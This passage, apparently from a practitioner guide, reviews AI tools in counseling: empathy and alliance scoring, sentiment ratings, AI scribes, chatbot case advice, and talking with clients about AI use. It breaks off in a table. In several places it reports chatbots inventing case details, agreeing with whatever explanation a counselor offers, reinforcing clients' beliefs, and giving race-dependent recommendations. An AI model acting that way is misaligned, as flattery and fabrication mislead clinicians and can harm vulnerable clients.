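The software first turns speech into text. In *The Association of Transformer-based Sentiment Analysis with Symptom Distress and Deterioration*, Faust, Awad and colleagues (2026) used one program to transcribe sessions at an online clinic in California and another to separate the two voices. A person then checked the transcript against the recording, corrected it and marked which speaker was the therapist. The researchers discarded recordings that produced too many errors. A product that shows a score minutes after the session has probably skipped the human check, so a bad phone line or a mix-up of the two speakers could distort the result.

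The software then rates the text. Some tools learn to do this from examples that people have rated. Others give a large language model a rubric, which defines each quality in writing and provides a scale for rating it. *Modeling of Therapist-Client Dynamics in Psychotherapy Using LLM-Based Assessments* (Chen, Swartz and colleagues, 2026) used a rubric that gives each therapist reply 0, 1 or 2 points each for expressing warmth or concern, showing an understanding of the client's feelings, and asking about those feelings, for a maximum of 6. The model had to cite the words that supported each rating. Because its ratings could vary, the researchers ran it three times and used the average.

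Chen and colleagues compared ratings from six models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, with those of trained students who were not clinicians. Overall agreement ranged from 0.71 to 0.80, where 1 is perfect. But GPT-4o-mini, which they used for most ratings, scored below 0.50 for fear, anxiety and depression, all of which matter particularly to counselors. The best model reached 0.66 for depression. Chen and colleagues note that measures used for clinical decisions should conventionally exceed 0.75, which theirs did not always do.

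Some tools show the passages behind each score, which helps a counselor check the score but can't show what the software left out. *CounselReflect* (Li, Du and colleagues, 2026) describes one such tool, built for people who seek support, and reports how well most of its components perform. The component that detects whether a reply shows understanding was right 92 percent of the time, but scored only 0.56 out of 1 on a measure that gives rare and common categories equal weight. Overall accuracy can hide such a weakness when most replies belong to one category, so a counselor should ask a vendor how often the software recognizes the rarer behaviors.

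### Software that estimates the alliance

In 2020, Goldberg and colleagues trained software to predict alliance ratings from therapy transcripts. According to *Automated Working Alliance Assessment in Psychological Counseling Using Gemini and XGBoost*, they converted the words into numbers and fitted a linear regression, a formula that gives each number a weight. The formula produced a score but no explanation that a counselor could use. In *A natural language processing approach reveals first-person pronoun usage and non-fluency*, Ryu, Heisig and colleagues (2023) looked for more specific signs in 28 transcripts, including how often therapists used first-person pronouns. That may interest researchers, but advising a counselor to say "I" more or less often is unlikely to repair a relationship with a client.

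The CARE model gives both a score and reasons for it. In *CARE*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) used 793 text-based sessions between 82 clients and their counselors on a Chinese online platform. After each session, the client rated 12 items about goals, tasks and the bond from 1 to 5. GPT-4o drafted explanations of why the client might have given each rating, and two experienced supervisors edited them. The researchers trained a language model on the sessions, ratings and explanations, then tested it on clients whose sessions were not in the training data.

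The table compares CARE with the counselors who conducted the sessions. The error is the average squared difference from the client's rating, so lower is better. The last row is calculated from the spread of the clients' ratings.

| | Goals | Tasks | Bond |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation with client's rating: counselor | .30 | .30 | .22 |
| Correlation with client's rating: CARE | .52 | .50 | .46 |
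| Error: counselor | 1.36 | 1.61 | 1.24 |
| Error: CARE | 1.00 | 1.05 | 0.70 |
| Error if every session got the average rating | 1.04 | 1.12 | 0.86 |

CARE was clearly better than the counselors at telling which sessions clients would rate highly. But its scores were typically about a point off on a five-point scale, and for goals and tasks they were barely more accurate than giving every session the average rating. A counselor could use CARE to choose which of 20 sessions to review, but shouldn't conclude from a score of 2.8 that the client is dissatisfied.

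Even the correlations may be too high, because during training the researchers kept the version of the model that correlated best with the ratings in each test group, then reported its performance on the same group. The correlations also combine sessions from different clients, so they don't show whether CARE detects changes in one client's opinion, which is what a counselor would most like to know.

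Li and colleagues also examined cases that CARE got wrong. One client came late and left early, but CARE inferred a high level of respect from the client's polite language. Another praised earlier counseling, then gave very short answers and stopped taking part, and CARE gave the praise too much weight. CARE's explanations need similar caution because they can fit the transcript without giving the client's actual reason. Experts judged them faithful to the conversations, but the supervisors who edited the training examples already knew the ratings, and the clients had not given their reasons.

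Human judgment may still add to what software can detect. In *Augmenting Interviewer Judgments of Patient Experience with Automatic Language Analysis*, Shi, Balazia and colleagues (2026) studied 106 conversations between depressed patients and research assistants. The assistants' estimates of how patients had experienced the conversation correlated .365 with the patients' own ratings, compared with .286 for the best software. Averaging the assistants' estimates with those of one model raised the correlation to .403. That small gain could be due to chance, and the conversations were not therapy, but the result is a reason for counselors to consider an AI score alongside their own impression.

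Matching a client's ratings also doesn't by itself improve therapy. Even if CARE matched them perfectly, the counselor would learn only what the client could report on a 12-item questionnaire. That would help when the client doesn't fill one in, but therapy would improve only if the counselor responded to the score in a way that helped. A counselor who tries to raise the score might respond unhelpfully. For example, if he learned that sessions with more talk of "our goals" score well, he could use the phrase more often without agreeing on any goals with his client.

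### What a negative transcript means

Faust and colleagues tested whether the emotional tone of a transcript reflects the client's distress. They used 751 sessions in which 11 therapists, mostly trainees, saw 94 clients. A language model rated each utterance from "very negative" (−2) to "very positive" (2), and the researchers averaged the ratings of the client's utterances, giving longer ones more weight. Clients with more negative averages tended to report more distress on the OQ-45, the questionnaire that also produces progress warnings. The correlation was −.31, so tone accounted for about 10 percent of the differences in distress.

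Average tone also differed between the questionnaire's alert categories, but clients with red alerts had the most negative tone under only one of its two methods for assigning alerts. Under the other method, clients with yellow alerts did. The statistical test treated sessions from the same client as independent, which makes such differences look more certain than they are. More importantly, clients filled in the questionnaire just before the session, so the study compared tone with their current status and didn't test whether tone predicts who will get worse later.

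In an example from the paper, the model wrongly labeled as negative a client's comment that recent conversations had "really been eye opening" and a remark about feeling "less overwhelm". Averaging reduces the effect of such mistakes only if the model also labels some remarks too positively.

Correct labels can mislead too, because a painful session may be useful. In transcripts from 37 clients, Chen and colleagues found that clients expressed slightly more sadness, fear and anxiety, and slightly less enjoyment, after more empathic replies. The depressed client's first conversation about her father would probably have scored as very negative, but it may have been what she needed.

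Faust and colleagues suggest that tone could be useful when no questionnaire is available. A correlation of −.31 seems too weak for that, except perhaps to help a supervisor choose sessions to review. If the client already fills in the OQ-45, the questionnaire measures distress much better.

### What feedback does for counselors and clients

The HAILEY trial, published in 2023, is the best-known trial of AI help with empathy. An AI system suggested changes while volunteer peer supporters wrote replies to people seeking help online. Their replies were rated 19.6 percent more empathetic than those of supporters who wrote without it. The trial measured the wording of the replies, not how much they helped.

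*Multi-dimensional Assessment and Explainable Feedback for Counselor Responses to Client Resistance* (2026) reports an experiment in which 43 novice counselors answered resistant clients in writing, then revised their answers. Those who received AI scores and explanations improved their answers much more than those who received no feedback. But the researchers' own model scored the revised answers, so the novices may partly have learned to write what the model scores highly. The experiment also didn't compare the AI feedback with a supervisor's comments, which might have worked just as well.

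*Artificial Intelligence in Clinical Supervision and Training of Psychologists* (da Silva, Ferreira and colleagues, 2026), a review of 73 sources, describes an older experiment by Tanana and colleagues. In it, 151 people who were not therapists practiced with a simulated client. Those who received automated feedback used 91 percent more reflections (replies that restate or build on what the client said) than the comparison group, and still used 76 percent more after the feedback stopped. Automated feedback can therefore teach a specific skill, at least within an exercise, but the experiment did not test whether counselors then use it well with clients.

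Evidence about the alliance comes from a trial in which humans gave the feedback. *Relationships Among Patients' Interpersonal Behaviors in Sessions* summarizes the trial, by Weck and colleagues, in which trainees treated patients with major depression. Independent raters scored the trainees' competence, and some trainees received the scores with suggestions for improvement. These trainees became more competent than the others, but they did not build better alliances, and their patients' depression did not improve more. Developers therefore can't assume that automated feedback will improve alliances or reduce depression, even if it makes counselors more competent.

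One small trial, *Effects of an Artificial Intelligence Platform for Behavioral Interventions* (Sadeh-Sharvit, Del Camp and colleagues, 2023), did measure client outcomes. It tested Eleos Health software that transcribes sessions, gives therapists feedback on their techniques, graphs questionnaire scores and drafts notes. The trial compared 23 clients whose therapists used the software with 24 whose therapists did not. Over two months, average depression scores fell from 9.1 to 6.0 with the software and from 8.4 to 6.7 without it.

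The paper concludes that the software led to better outcomes, but its own tests found no significant difference between the groups in how depression or anxiety changed. Only 32 of the 47 clients provided outcome scores. The therapists chose which group to join, so the more enthusiastic ones may have chosen the software. Their clients also attended more sessions (5.2 on average, against 3.1), which could have helped them regardless of the software. The lead author was affiliated with Eleos Health. The study didn't measure the alliance.

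*Enhancing the quality of cognitive behavioral therapy in community mental health* describes a larger test, Project AFFECT, which is designed to measure how AI feedback affects therapists' skills and clients' outcomes in a public mental health system. It may give a better answer, but the paper is a protocol without results. For now, a counselor can reasonably use session feedback to practice a skill but shouldn't expect it to improve a client's symptoms.

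### A low empathy score

Suppose the counselor in the opening case uses software with a rubric like that of Chen and colleagues, and his client has agreed to the recording. His replies usually average 2.5 points out of 6, but in the eighth session they average 1.2. The software highlights ten minutes in which he says little except "Mm", "Yes" and "Take your time".

He listens to those ten minutes. The client is talking about her father when she stops and begins to cry. The counselor waits almost a minute, and then she tells him something she has never told anyone. The transcript contains his three words but not the silence that followed. The software applied its rubric correctly, because the words alone express little warmth or understanding. But a higher-scoring reply might have interrupted her.

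As he keeps listening, he hears her say, "It doesn't matter anyway," and hears himself start planning the week with her. He had missed the remark during the session. The software hadn't highlighted it either, but he found it because the low score led him to listen again. He can return to it with her at the next session or play the passage to his supervisor.

A session score should therefore prompt reflection or supervision, and the counselor should listen to the recording before accepting a criticism. He should also review some high-scoring sessions, since warm phrases can hide a disagreement. Ranking counselors by their scores would undermine this reflection, because a counselor who knows that silence lowers his score has a reason to talk more.

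### Faults of language models

Language models sometimes invent details that sound as convincing as the rest of their output. If a counselor describes a depressed woman, a chatbot may mention her "critical mother" even though the counselor said nothing about her mother. Da Silva and colleagues summarize a study by Herschbach and colleagues in which 85 percent of real-time AI feedback was at least partly correct. About one comment in seven was wrong, and partly correct advice may still be bad.

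A model can also give different answers to the same question, because models usually choose their words with some randomness. Chen and colleagues averaged three runs for this reason, and the developers of CARE used a setting that largely removes the randomness. A counselor who asks a chatbot once sees only one of its possible answers. But consistent answers can still be wrong, since a model can repeat the same mistake. *Distinct Profiles of Run-to-Run Score Reliability and Expert-Panel Alignment* (2025) therefore assesses consistency and agreement with experts separately for four models that scored simulated Japanese counseling.

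Text also leaves out much of a session. "I'm fine" may be true, sarcastic or an attempt to end the conversation, and a counselor can usually hear the difference. Chen and colleagues say that emotions such as depression are hard to rate partly because text lacks tone of voice and facial expression. A model that also receives the audio could detect some of these cues, but it would still have little information about what silence means between a particular counselor and client.

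A model's cultural misunderstandings are harder for a counselor to notice if he shares its assumptions. A client who says that her dead grandmother advises her may be describing an ordinary part of mourning in her community, but a model could suggest psychosis. Faust and colleagues warn that transcription and tone ratings may be less accurate for people who speak a nonstandard dialect or English as an additional language. Da Silva and colleagues cite Bouguettaya and Aboujaoude, who compared four language models and found that their psychiatric recommendations differed by race in otherwise comparable cases.

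Newer models may make fewer of these mistakes. But Chen and colleagues tested recent models on rating short passages against a rubric, and good results on that task are weak evidence that the same models would explain a whole case well.

### When a scribe suggests a diagnosis or next step

AI scribes mainly save time. In the Eleos trial, therapists who used the software submitted their notes after 14 hours on average, compared with 69 hours for the others. Their notes were also shorter, at 263 words instead of 318. The researchers counted grammatical mistakes and looked for the required parts of a note, but did not report checking whether the notes were accurate.

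Small errors in a note can be serious. If a client says, "I used to think about ending it," and the software writes "reports thoughts of ending it," the draft makes past suicidal thoughts look current. The software could also drop a "not" or attribute the counselor's example to the client. The counselor should correct the draft the same day, while they still remember the conversation.

Counselors' memory of a session helps them less in judging AI suggestions than in judging AI feedback. Gemma Sharp, the lead expert on the Australian Psychological Society's (APS) guidelines for AI, says in APS's *Using AI in psychological practice* that some scribes now suggest next steps for a client. She worries that clinicians will rely on these suggestions instead of their own judgment, and that generic suggestions will seem more authoritative than they are and narrow clinicians' thinking. A tired clinician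 may also copy and paste the output, which is one form of automation bias.

Suppose a new client talks for most of a session about worry, poor sleep and tense shoulders, and the AI scribe suggests generalized anxiety disorder. The suggestion fits everything she said, but the diagnosis requires at least six months of excessive worry, and the counselor hasn't asked how long she has been worrying. When the counselor asks, the client says the worry began five weeks ago, after her employer announced layoffs. She may need help, but she doesn't meet the criteria for this diagnosis.

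Counselors should keep a suggested diagnosis or next step out of the client's record until they have independent grounds for it. For a diagnosis, these could be the client's answers to questions about each criterion, or a structured interview. For a next step, they could be a problem the counselor and client have identified together and a reason to expect the step to help. Rereading the scribe's summary doesn't count, because the same software produced both the summary and the suggestion.

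A scribe that uses earlier notes could repeat an unconfirmed diagnosis as part of the client's history, making a single guess look like two separate findings. The safest solution is to switch suggestions off or display them outside the note. Counselors can't always delete them, because APS considers AI-generated content part of the clinical record. A counselor who has to keep a suggestion should label it as AI-generated and unconfirmed.

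### Asking a chatbot about a case

Many counselors already use chatbots to plan treatment, but there is little evidence about the quality of the advice. Da Silva and colleagues mention a study by Hsieh and colleagues in which experts judged case formulations written by ChatGPT. A formulation explains what caused a client's difficulties and what keeps them going. Experts may accept one because it is coherent and uses the right concepts, but several coherent explanations may fit the same short description of a client, and some or all of them will be wrong.

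Da Silva and colleagues recommend that trainees treat an AI-generated formulation as a source of hypotheses to justify and revise with evidence from the case. This is sensible for experienced counselors too. A chatbot may suggest a possibility the counselor overlooked, such as a medical cause of low mood, and this can be useful even if most of its other suggestions are wrong.

A counselor can test whether a chatbot is only agreeing with him. Suppose the counselor in the opening case leaves out anything that could identify his client and writes, "She is getting worse because she has finally started to grieve. Does that make sense?" The chatbot will probably say yes. He can then start a new conversation, give the same facts, and write that she is getting worse because he brought up painful memories too early. If the chatbot agrees again, its agreement is not evidence for either explanation.

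A better request gives the facts, including those that don't fit the counselor's favorite explanation, but leaves out his theory. He can ask for several explanations and what he would expect to find if each were wrong. He should also compare the answer with what he typed and remove any details the chatbot added.

Then he can test the explanations against the client's account. If talking about her father made her worse, her scores should have risen after she first mentioned him. If they were already rising after the third session, something else must have started the decline. He can ask, "When did you first notice that things were getting harder?" without telling her which answer he expects. She may say that her hours at work changed that month and she has slept badly ever since. The chatbot had no information about the new hours because he hadn't known about them.

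## Discussing AI-derived information with the client

The counselor in the opening case didn't tell his client that a chatbot's list of explanations had led him to ask when things had started to get harder. That was probably fine, since it is an ordinary question and he acted only on her answer. But if he had stopped the conversations about her father because of the progress warning and told her only that it was "time to try something new", he would have hidden the reason for a change in her care.

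### Whether to share the output, a question or nothing yet

A counselor should usually tell the client about a progress warning. The warning comes from the client's own answers, and she may be able to explain it easily. For example, she may have filled in the form the day after a funeral. If the counselor only asks vaguely how she is, she won't know about the warning and can't correct it if it's wrong.

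When a chatbot offers an idea about the case, it is often better for the counselor to share only the question it raises. Saying "An AI thinks you may have been traumatized as a child" makes a guess sound like a finding, and the client may start searching her memory for something that fits. Asking "What was it like at home when you were small?" lets her describe her childhood in her own words. AI feedback on the counselor's technique can also stay between him and his supervisor. But if a low empathy score leads him to replay a session and he hears a remark he missed, he can tell her: "I listened to last week's recording again, and I noticed something I should have asked you about."

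Sometimes the counselor should wait before discussing a warning with the client. He may need to check whether blank answers produced it, or the client may have just described her mother's death and only five minutes of the session remain. If he waits, he should decide when he will raise it, normally at the next session, so that he doesn't put it off indefinitely. A suicide-risk flag rarely allows such a delay.

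Whichever of these choices a counselor makes, he may not conceal an output that changed the client's care. If an honest answer to the question "Why are you suggesting this?" would include the output, he should mention it before the client agrees to the change. This also applies when an output leads to less care. If a client's sessions go from weekly to monthly because software predicted a good recovery, she may never think to ask about software, so she depends on the counselor to bring it up.

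A bad forecast could discourage a client and so help bring about the outcome it predicts. The trial of depression-screening feedback described earlier couldn't rule out some early harm, so counselors have good reason to choose their words and timing carefully. If the client said at the first appointment that she would rather not hear predictions, the counselor can leave out the details. He should still tell her when her scores are part of the reason for a proposed change.

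### What research on shared feedback supports

There is little direct evidence on showing clients their progress data, apart from the two conflicting studies that Lambert summarized. More research has examined collaborative assessment, in which a psychologist and client go through psychological test results together.

Hovmand, Storebø and colleagues (2022), in *What is the effect of using collaborative assessment on symptomatology*, describe Therapeutic Assessment, a version of collaborative assessment. The client first says what she would like to learn from the tests. She might ask, "Why do I push people away when they try to help?" The therapist uses the results to answer her questions, treats her as an expert on herself, and gives her a report in simple language.

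In 2010, Poston and Hanson pooled 17 studies of collaborative assessment with a total of 1,496 participants. Hovmand and colleagues report that the average effect was d = 0.42 (95 percent confidence interval 0.32 to 0.53). With an effect of that size, a person who had collaborative assessment has about a 62 percent chance of a better result than a person who did not. Lilienfeld, Garb and Wood objected that the analysis included too wide a range of studies. Hanson and Poston then removed three studies, and the average effect fell only to 0.40.

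The main problem, which removing three studies did not solve, is that the studies differed too much for a counselor to infer from their average what to expect with a depressed client. Participants ranged from healthy people in career counseling to people with suicidal tendencies, and outcomes ranged from weekly alcohol consumption to the "depth" of a session. Some studies were not randomized, and nobody had assessed each one's risk of bias.

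A narrower analysis by Durosini and Aschieri in 2021 covered nine studies of Therapeutic Assessment with 491 participants. The effect was 0.46 on measures of the treatment process and 0.34 on symptoms (confidence interval 0.06 to 0.63). Hovmand and colleagues find many of the same weaknesses in this analysis. *Effectiveness of outpatient and community treatments* reports a less favorable trial among people diagnosed with personality disorder, in which Therapeutic Assessment reduced symptoms no more than another single session, which focused on the patient's goals. Some of the benefit in other studies may therefore come from the attention and preparation that clients receive rather than from the tests.

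*Social phobia and evasiveness*, a trial protocol, cites controlled trials in which clients who had a collaborative assessment formed a better alliance with their next therapist. So going through test results with a client doesn't have to damage the relationship and may help it.

But these clients discussed a set of tests with a trained assessor who had asked what they wanted to know. A client who receives a progress warning hears about a single number she may not have asked for. The research is therefore better evidence about how to share an output than about whether sharing one improves therapy. A counselor can borrow the most useful feature of these assessments, the client's own questions, by asking at the first appointment, "Is there anything you'd like these questionnaires to help us find out?" A client who wants to know whether visits to her mother set her back has her own reason to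 look at the scores.

### The same warning, told badly and well

Suppose the depressed client sits down for her sixth session, and the counselor looks up from his screen and says, "The system has flagged you as deteriorating. I think it's because of what we've been doing about your father, so I'd like to leave that alone and go back to planning your week. Is that all right?" She agrees, answers his questions for the rest of the hour, and doesn't mention her father again.

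The counselor has told the client the truth about the warning, but he has handled almost everything else badly. She doesn't know what "the system" is, and the word "deteriorating" presents a prediction as a fact about her. He also explained her decline before she could say anything about it, and he asked for her agreement after he had already decided, so her "yes" means very little.

In a better version, the counselor first names the source and says how uncertain the warning is. "You know the program that compares your questionnaires with other people's? It gave me a warning this week because your scores are higher than usual for someone who started where you did. About one in five people who get this warning end therapy feeling worse than when they started, so it's usually wrong. I'd rather ask you than guess. How does it fit with how you've been?"

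She is quiet for a moment. "I thought you'd be disappointed," she says. "I'm hardly sleeping. They changed my shifts." He asks about the shifts, and only then tells her he had also wondered about the conversations about her father. She says those conversations are hard, but she doesn't want to stop. They agree to keep going, to plan her week around the new hours, and to look at her scores together after three more sessions.

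The "one in five" comes from Lambert's figures for the OQ-45, so a counselor who uses different software needs the figure for that tool. If the vendor has none, he can say "I don't know how often it's right" instead. He should also explain why he is asking despite the uncertainty, because a client who hears only that the warning is usually wrong may wonder why he brought it up.

He asks for her view first because his own would influence it. If he had begun with his theory about her father, she might have agreed with him and never mentioned the shifts. He also doesn't mention his surprise at the warning, because "You've seemed so much better," though it sounds kind, would make it harder for her to say that she wasn't.

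If the counselor opens every session by asking the client how she is, he can ask before mentioning the warning, so that her answer is completely independent of it. But if he questions her unusually closely, hears that she is fine and then brings up the warning, she may feel that he set a trap.

The client may also disagree with the warning. If she says that she had the flu that week and feels fine, the counselor doesn't need to persuade her otherwise. He can say that the flu may well explain the high score, and ask whether he may raise the warning again if her next two scores are also high. If she asks what he thinks, he should tell her, including any remaining worry.

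### How many clients use chatbots, and how many say so

Clients also bring AI-derived information to the counselor. In the newest large survey of young Americans, which covered 1,500 people aged 18 to 24, 34 percent had used a chatbot for mental health support and 27 percent had done so in the past month (HealthDay, *One-Third Of Young Adults Have Used AI Chatbots For Mental Health Help*, 2026). Recent users were 2.2 times as likely as others to have significant symptoms of depression. Because the survey was taken at one point in time, it can't show whether chatbots worsen depression or people with depression are more likely to use them.

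*One-third of users employ AI for mental health support* (Gawel, 2026) cites another study's finding that nearly a third of adults who use generative AI use it for help with their mental health, as do almost half of users with severe psychological distress. Many of these people have no counselor. In a poll described by KFF Health News, nearly 60 percent of adults who had used a chatbot for mental health did not follow up with a professional.

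It is harder to find out how many clients tell their therapists that they use AI. The European therapy platform It's Complicated asked about this for *The Third in the Room*, a November 2026 report based on 324 clients and therapy seekers and 300 therapists. Balick (2026), a psychotherapist who contributed a short comment to the report, gives two incompatible versions of the result in his newsletter *Clients are supplementing therapy with AI*. He writes in the headline that six in ten clients who use AI do not tell their therapist, but in the text that six in ten do. The share who do not tell could therefore be about 60 percent or about 40 percent, and either figure needs to be checked against the report before it is quoted.

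Even the correct figure would be rough. It's Complicated makes its money by connecting people with human therapists, and it recruited respondents through an open call that also promoted its matching service. Some respondents were still looking for a therapist and had nobody to tell. In the previous year's survey, It's Complicated (2025) found that 52.4 percent of 225 clients used AI for mental health or well-being. If the share was similar in 2026, the disclosure figure is based on about 170 people at most, which would give a margin of error of 7 or 8 percentage points even in a random sample.

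The two versions lead a counselor to much the same conclusion, because at least four in ten of the surveyed clients who used AI had kept it to themselves. According to Sentio, a training institute, an American Psychological Association article that features Sentio's research also describes this use as largely invisible in the therapy room. This is compatible with the association's finding that most psychologists have heard about AI use from at least one patient.

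Some clients may not mention their AI use because they expect disapproval. PhillyVoice's *Young adults who use AI for mental health* (2026) reports that in the survey of young adults, feeling "less judged" was the second most common reason for using a chatbot, after its constant availability. Balick similarly reports that in the European survey, 47 percent of clients who used AI found it easier to open up to a chatbot than to a therapist, while 13 percent found it harder. Other clients probably don't think their AI use is worth mentioning, much as they wouldn't mention a web search.

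### Asking about chatbot use without judgment

Saba and Weeks (2026) urge clinicians to ask patients how they use AI and recommend ways to help patients navigate that use. Their two-page article, *Patients use AI-clinicians should ask how*, appeared in *JAMA Psychiatry* in April 2026. According to InsideHook's *Therapists Should Ask Patients About Their AI Use* (2026), they argue that professional guidance has concentrated on how clinicians should use AI and paid less attention to conversations about patients' use.

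In an NPR interview published by KIOS as *'How are you using AI?' Your therapist should ask you that question*, Saba, a social work researcher at New York University, explained how therapists can ask clients about their AI use. He compares the question to those clinicians already ask about sleep, exercise or alcohol, and he doesn't assume that the answer is good or bad news. He suggests that the therapist first normalize the behavior by mentioning that they hear from many people who use tools like ChatGPT for emotional support, then ask whether the client has tried it.

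If the client says yes, Saba and Weeks suggest asking what was helpful and whether anything was unhelpful or caused problems. The therapist can then offer to explain the risks, such as many AI companies training their models on users' conversations. Keeping that order makes sense because a client who has just admitted to something she thought her counselor would dislike may hear an immediate warning about privacy as a reprimand.

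Counselors may find the neutral tone difficult to maintain. Health Populi's *Most psychologists say their patients use AI for mental health support* (2026) reports that 97 percent of psychologists in the American Psychological Association's 2026 survey believed that chatbots could unintentionally reinforce negative behavior. A counselor who shares this worry can easily reveal it by asking, "You're not using ChatGPT for this, are you?"

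Vaile Wright of the American Psychological Association told NPR that Saba and Weeks's recommendations closely match the health advisory the association released in November 2025. According to the advisory, a chatbot may suit some people as a supplement to therapy with a human, but not as a substitute. Wright gave the example of a client who has marital problems and talks to a chatbot instead of having the difficult conversation with her spouse. A counselor who knows this can better understand why nothing is changing and help her prepare for that conversation.

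Clients may also have told a chatbot things that they haven't told anyone else. The psychiatrist Tom Insel, a former director of the National Institute of Mental Health, mentioned suicidal thoughts as an example. Saba hopes that clients will bring the actual conversations to therapy. But the client should choose which parts to show, because a counselor who asks to scroll through the client's phone would repeat the intrusion that made the chatbot attractive.

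It also helps to ask how much the client uses the chatbot. This question is part of a framework that more than a dozen clinicians worked on, as described by the Anxiety and Depression Association of America. According to Scientific American, more than a third of psychologists whose patients used AI for therapy or companionship saw some dependency on it. Someone who uses a chatbot once a month to plan a session is in a different position from someone who can't sleep until it has reassured her. Balick quotes a client in Portugal who found it comforting to unload her thoughts but "easy to get stuck in a rumination loop."

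All of this is expert advice, and there seems to be no trial of whether asking clients about chatbots improves therapy. But asking takes a minute and is unlikely to do harm if the counselor does it kindly. An intake form is a good place for the question, provided the counselor asks again later, since a client who had never used a chatbot at intake may be using one every night within three months.

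### A client who arrives with a chatbot's diagnosis

Suppose a client who has been seeing a counselor for anxiety tells him she has attention-deficit/hyperactivity disorder (ADHD). She says that she asked ChatGPT and that ADHD explains everything. The counselor could correctly tell her that chatbots can't diagnose people, but she might then stop showing him what she finds, and she might be right about the ADHD.

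The counselor first asks the client to show him what she typed, because the AI's answer depends on it. She had written, "I can't concentrate, I lose things and I never finish anything. Could I have ADHD?" She had suggested the diagnosis herself and listed only symptoms that fit it, without mentioning that she sleeps five hours a night or that she worries through most of her lessons. The counselor can point this out without criticizing her: "You gave it three good examples. I wonder how it would have answered if you'd also mentioned your sleep." Under the Illinois Act, reading the old conversation together is safer than starting a new one in the session.

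Then he asks what the answer meant to her. She begins to cry and says that she has thought of herself as lazy since she was nine, and this was the first explanation that didn't make it her fault. That matters whether or not she has ADHD. He could have missed it by going straight to the diagnostic criteria, even if he had been right about them.

Next, they look at what fits, because a chatbot's suggestion can be useful even when it was made without good grounds. She does lose things, and her half-marked essays have come up in several sessions. The counselor should say so, and also admit that he had attributed the unfinished work to anxiety without asking about much else.

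They also need to work out what requires a proper assessment. An adult can be diagnosed with ADHD only if several symptoms were present before the age of 12 and occur in more than one setting. Her memory of being "lazy" at nine is a clue, but children are called lazy for many reasons. They could learn more from old school reports or a conversation with her sister. Poor sleep and anxiety can also cause trouble concentrating, so it would help to know whether she could concentrate during calmer years. If the counselor isn't trained to assess ADHD, he should refer her to someone who is. Until she has been assessed, he should record her question ("client asks whether she has ADHD") rather than a diagnosis.

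Before they finish, he asks whether she has changed anything because of the chatbot's answer. She has taken two of her brother's ADHD tablets. Stimulants can worsen anxiety and sleep and are risky for people with some heart conditions, so he advises her not to take any more and to speak to her doctor or a pharmacist that day. Another client might be in danger because she has stopped taking a medication, or because a belief has become more extreme after a chatbot agreed with it for weeks. InsideHook mentions a *New York Times* investigation in which therapists reported delusional behavior in patients after chatbot use. He also asks whether she has told the chatbot anything she has found hard to tell him. If her reply involves suicide, he turns to that at once and leaves the diagnosis for later.

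At the end, they agree that he will arrange the referral, she will look for her school reports, and they will keep working on her sleep, which needs attention whichever explanation is right. She leaves without a diagnosis, but she hasn't had to defend herself for asking.

The same approach works when a client brings advice from a chatbot. Therapist Alli Spotts-De Lazzer tested a chatbot on communication and boundary problems in her own life. Furbay reports in *Real therapists cite dangers of AI counseling* that it repeatedly steered her away from statements about her own feelings and toward "you" statements, which can sound accusing. The suggestions improved only when she used her professional knowledge to narrow her requests, which most clients can't do. She now asks her clients how the AI made them feel. If a client wants to send her husband a message that a chatbot wrote, the counselor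 can ask how she thinks he will feel when he reads it, and which sentences sound like her.

### Noticing and repairing a rupture

A client who is upset about AI may say so directly: "So you believe a computer more than me." Withdrawal is harder to notice. The client may give shorter answers, agree with everything, report milder symptoms on her questionnaire or cancel an appointment. Molly Quinn, the librarian in Arkansas, kept talking after she noticed the recording, so her therapist may have thought the session went well.

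None of these signs proves AI is the cause. A client may cancel because her car broke down, for example. But when the change follows a new tool or a conversation about an output, the counselor should ask about it. The counselor might say, "You've seemed quieter since I told you about that warning. Did I say something that bothered you?" This is easier to answer than "Is everything okay?", and most people just say yes to that question.

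Then the counselor needs to find out what hurt the client before he explains anything. The Mary Sue quotes Quinn saying her therapist had "completely disregarded something I said I was not comfortable with". The therapist could have answered that complaint directly by saying, "You asked for time to think, and I started recording before you'd said yes. I shouldn't have done that." The same answer would apply even if the therapist had misunderstood her. "I'm sorry if the recording upset you" would have implied that the problem was Quinn's sensitivity.

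The counselor should also fix what he can. He can switch the tool off while they talk, find out whether he and the vendor can delete the recording, and tell the client exactly what will remain. He shouldn't promise to erase everything before checking, because the law may require him to keep parts of the record, and breaking a second promise would be worse than breaking the first.

If the client feels that the counselor trusted a score over her, he can apologize for how he raised his concern without pretending he is no longer concerned. He might say, "I made it sound as if the number mattered more than what you tell me. I'm still a little worried about your sleep, and I'd like to hear what you make of it." If he withdrew a reasonable concern just to smooth things over, she would learn that he changes his professional opinion when she is displeased with him.

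A counselor can also cause a rupture by dismissing what a client's chatbot told her. If he brushed off the diagnosis the teacher showed him on her phone last week and she has been curt since, he could say, "I was too quick to brush off what you showed me, and I never asked why it mattered to you. Could we look at it again?" He can do this without agreeing with the diagnosis.

There are reasons to expect such repairs to help, but the evidence is indirect. Cadena and colleagues maintain that a repaired rupture can strengthen the alliance. Balick draws on the psychoanalyst Heinz Kohut, who argued that people grow when someone who mostly understands them sometimes fails to, by a tolerable amount. Balick thinks working through such failures with another person is healing, and that a chatbot that always agrees can't offer this. That is a theory about therapy in general, and no trial seems to have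 tested how to repair a rupture over AI. Clients who can voice a complaint and stay in therapy may also have done well anyway, so a good outcome after a repair doesn't prove the repair caused it.

One conversation may not be enough, so the counselor can ask again two or three sessions later, when the client has had time to see whether he kept his word. Some clients will leave despite a sincere apology. The counselor can still help them find another counselor and tell them which AI-generated notes are in their record, since the new counselor may ask to see it.

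## Keeping the decision with the counselor

Being able to override any output keeps a counselor in charge, but it doesn't by itself improve his decisions. For about a century, researchers have compared professionals' forecasts with those made by formulas, and the formulas have usually done at least as well. A counselor who overrides a well-tested tool whenever its output feels wrong will probably make more mistakes than one who always follows it.

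### How professionals have fared against formulas

In his 1954 book *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*, the psychologist Paul Meehl compared two ways of predicting an outcome for a person. A professional can weigh information about the person informally, or a fixed rule can use how often the outcome occurred among similar people in the past. Progress warnings and suicide-risk scores come from fixed rules, whether or not their vendors call them AI.

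*The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making* (Recht, 2025) describes the earliest comparison Meehl found between statistical and expert predictions. In the 1920s, the sociologist Ernest Burgess collected 21 facts about each man who came before the Illinois Parole Board, such as his age, offense and work history. He scored each fact 0 or 1, added up the points, and predicted that men with at least ten would not violate parole. Two prison psychiatrists made their own predictions.

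| | Correct among men expected to keep parole | Correct among men expected to violate it |
|---|---|---|
| First psychiatrist | 85% | 30% |
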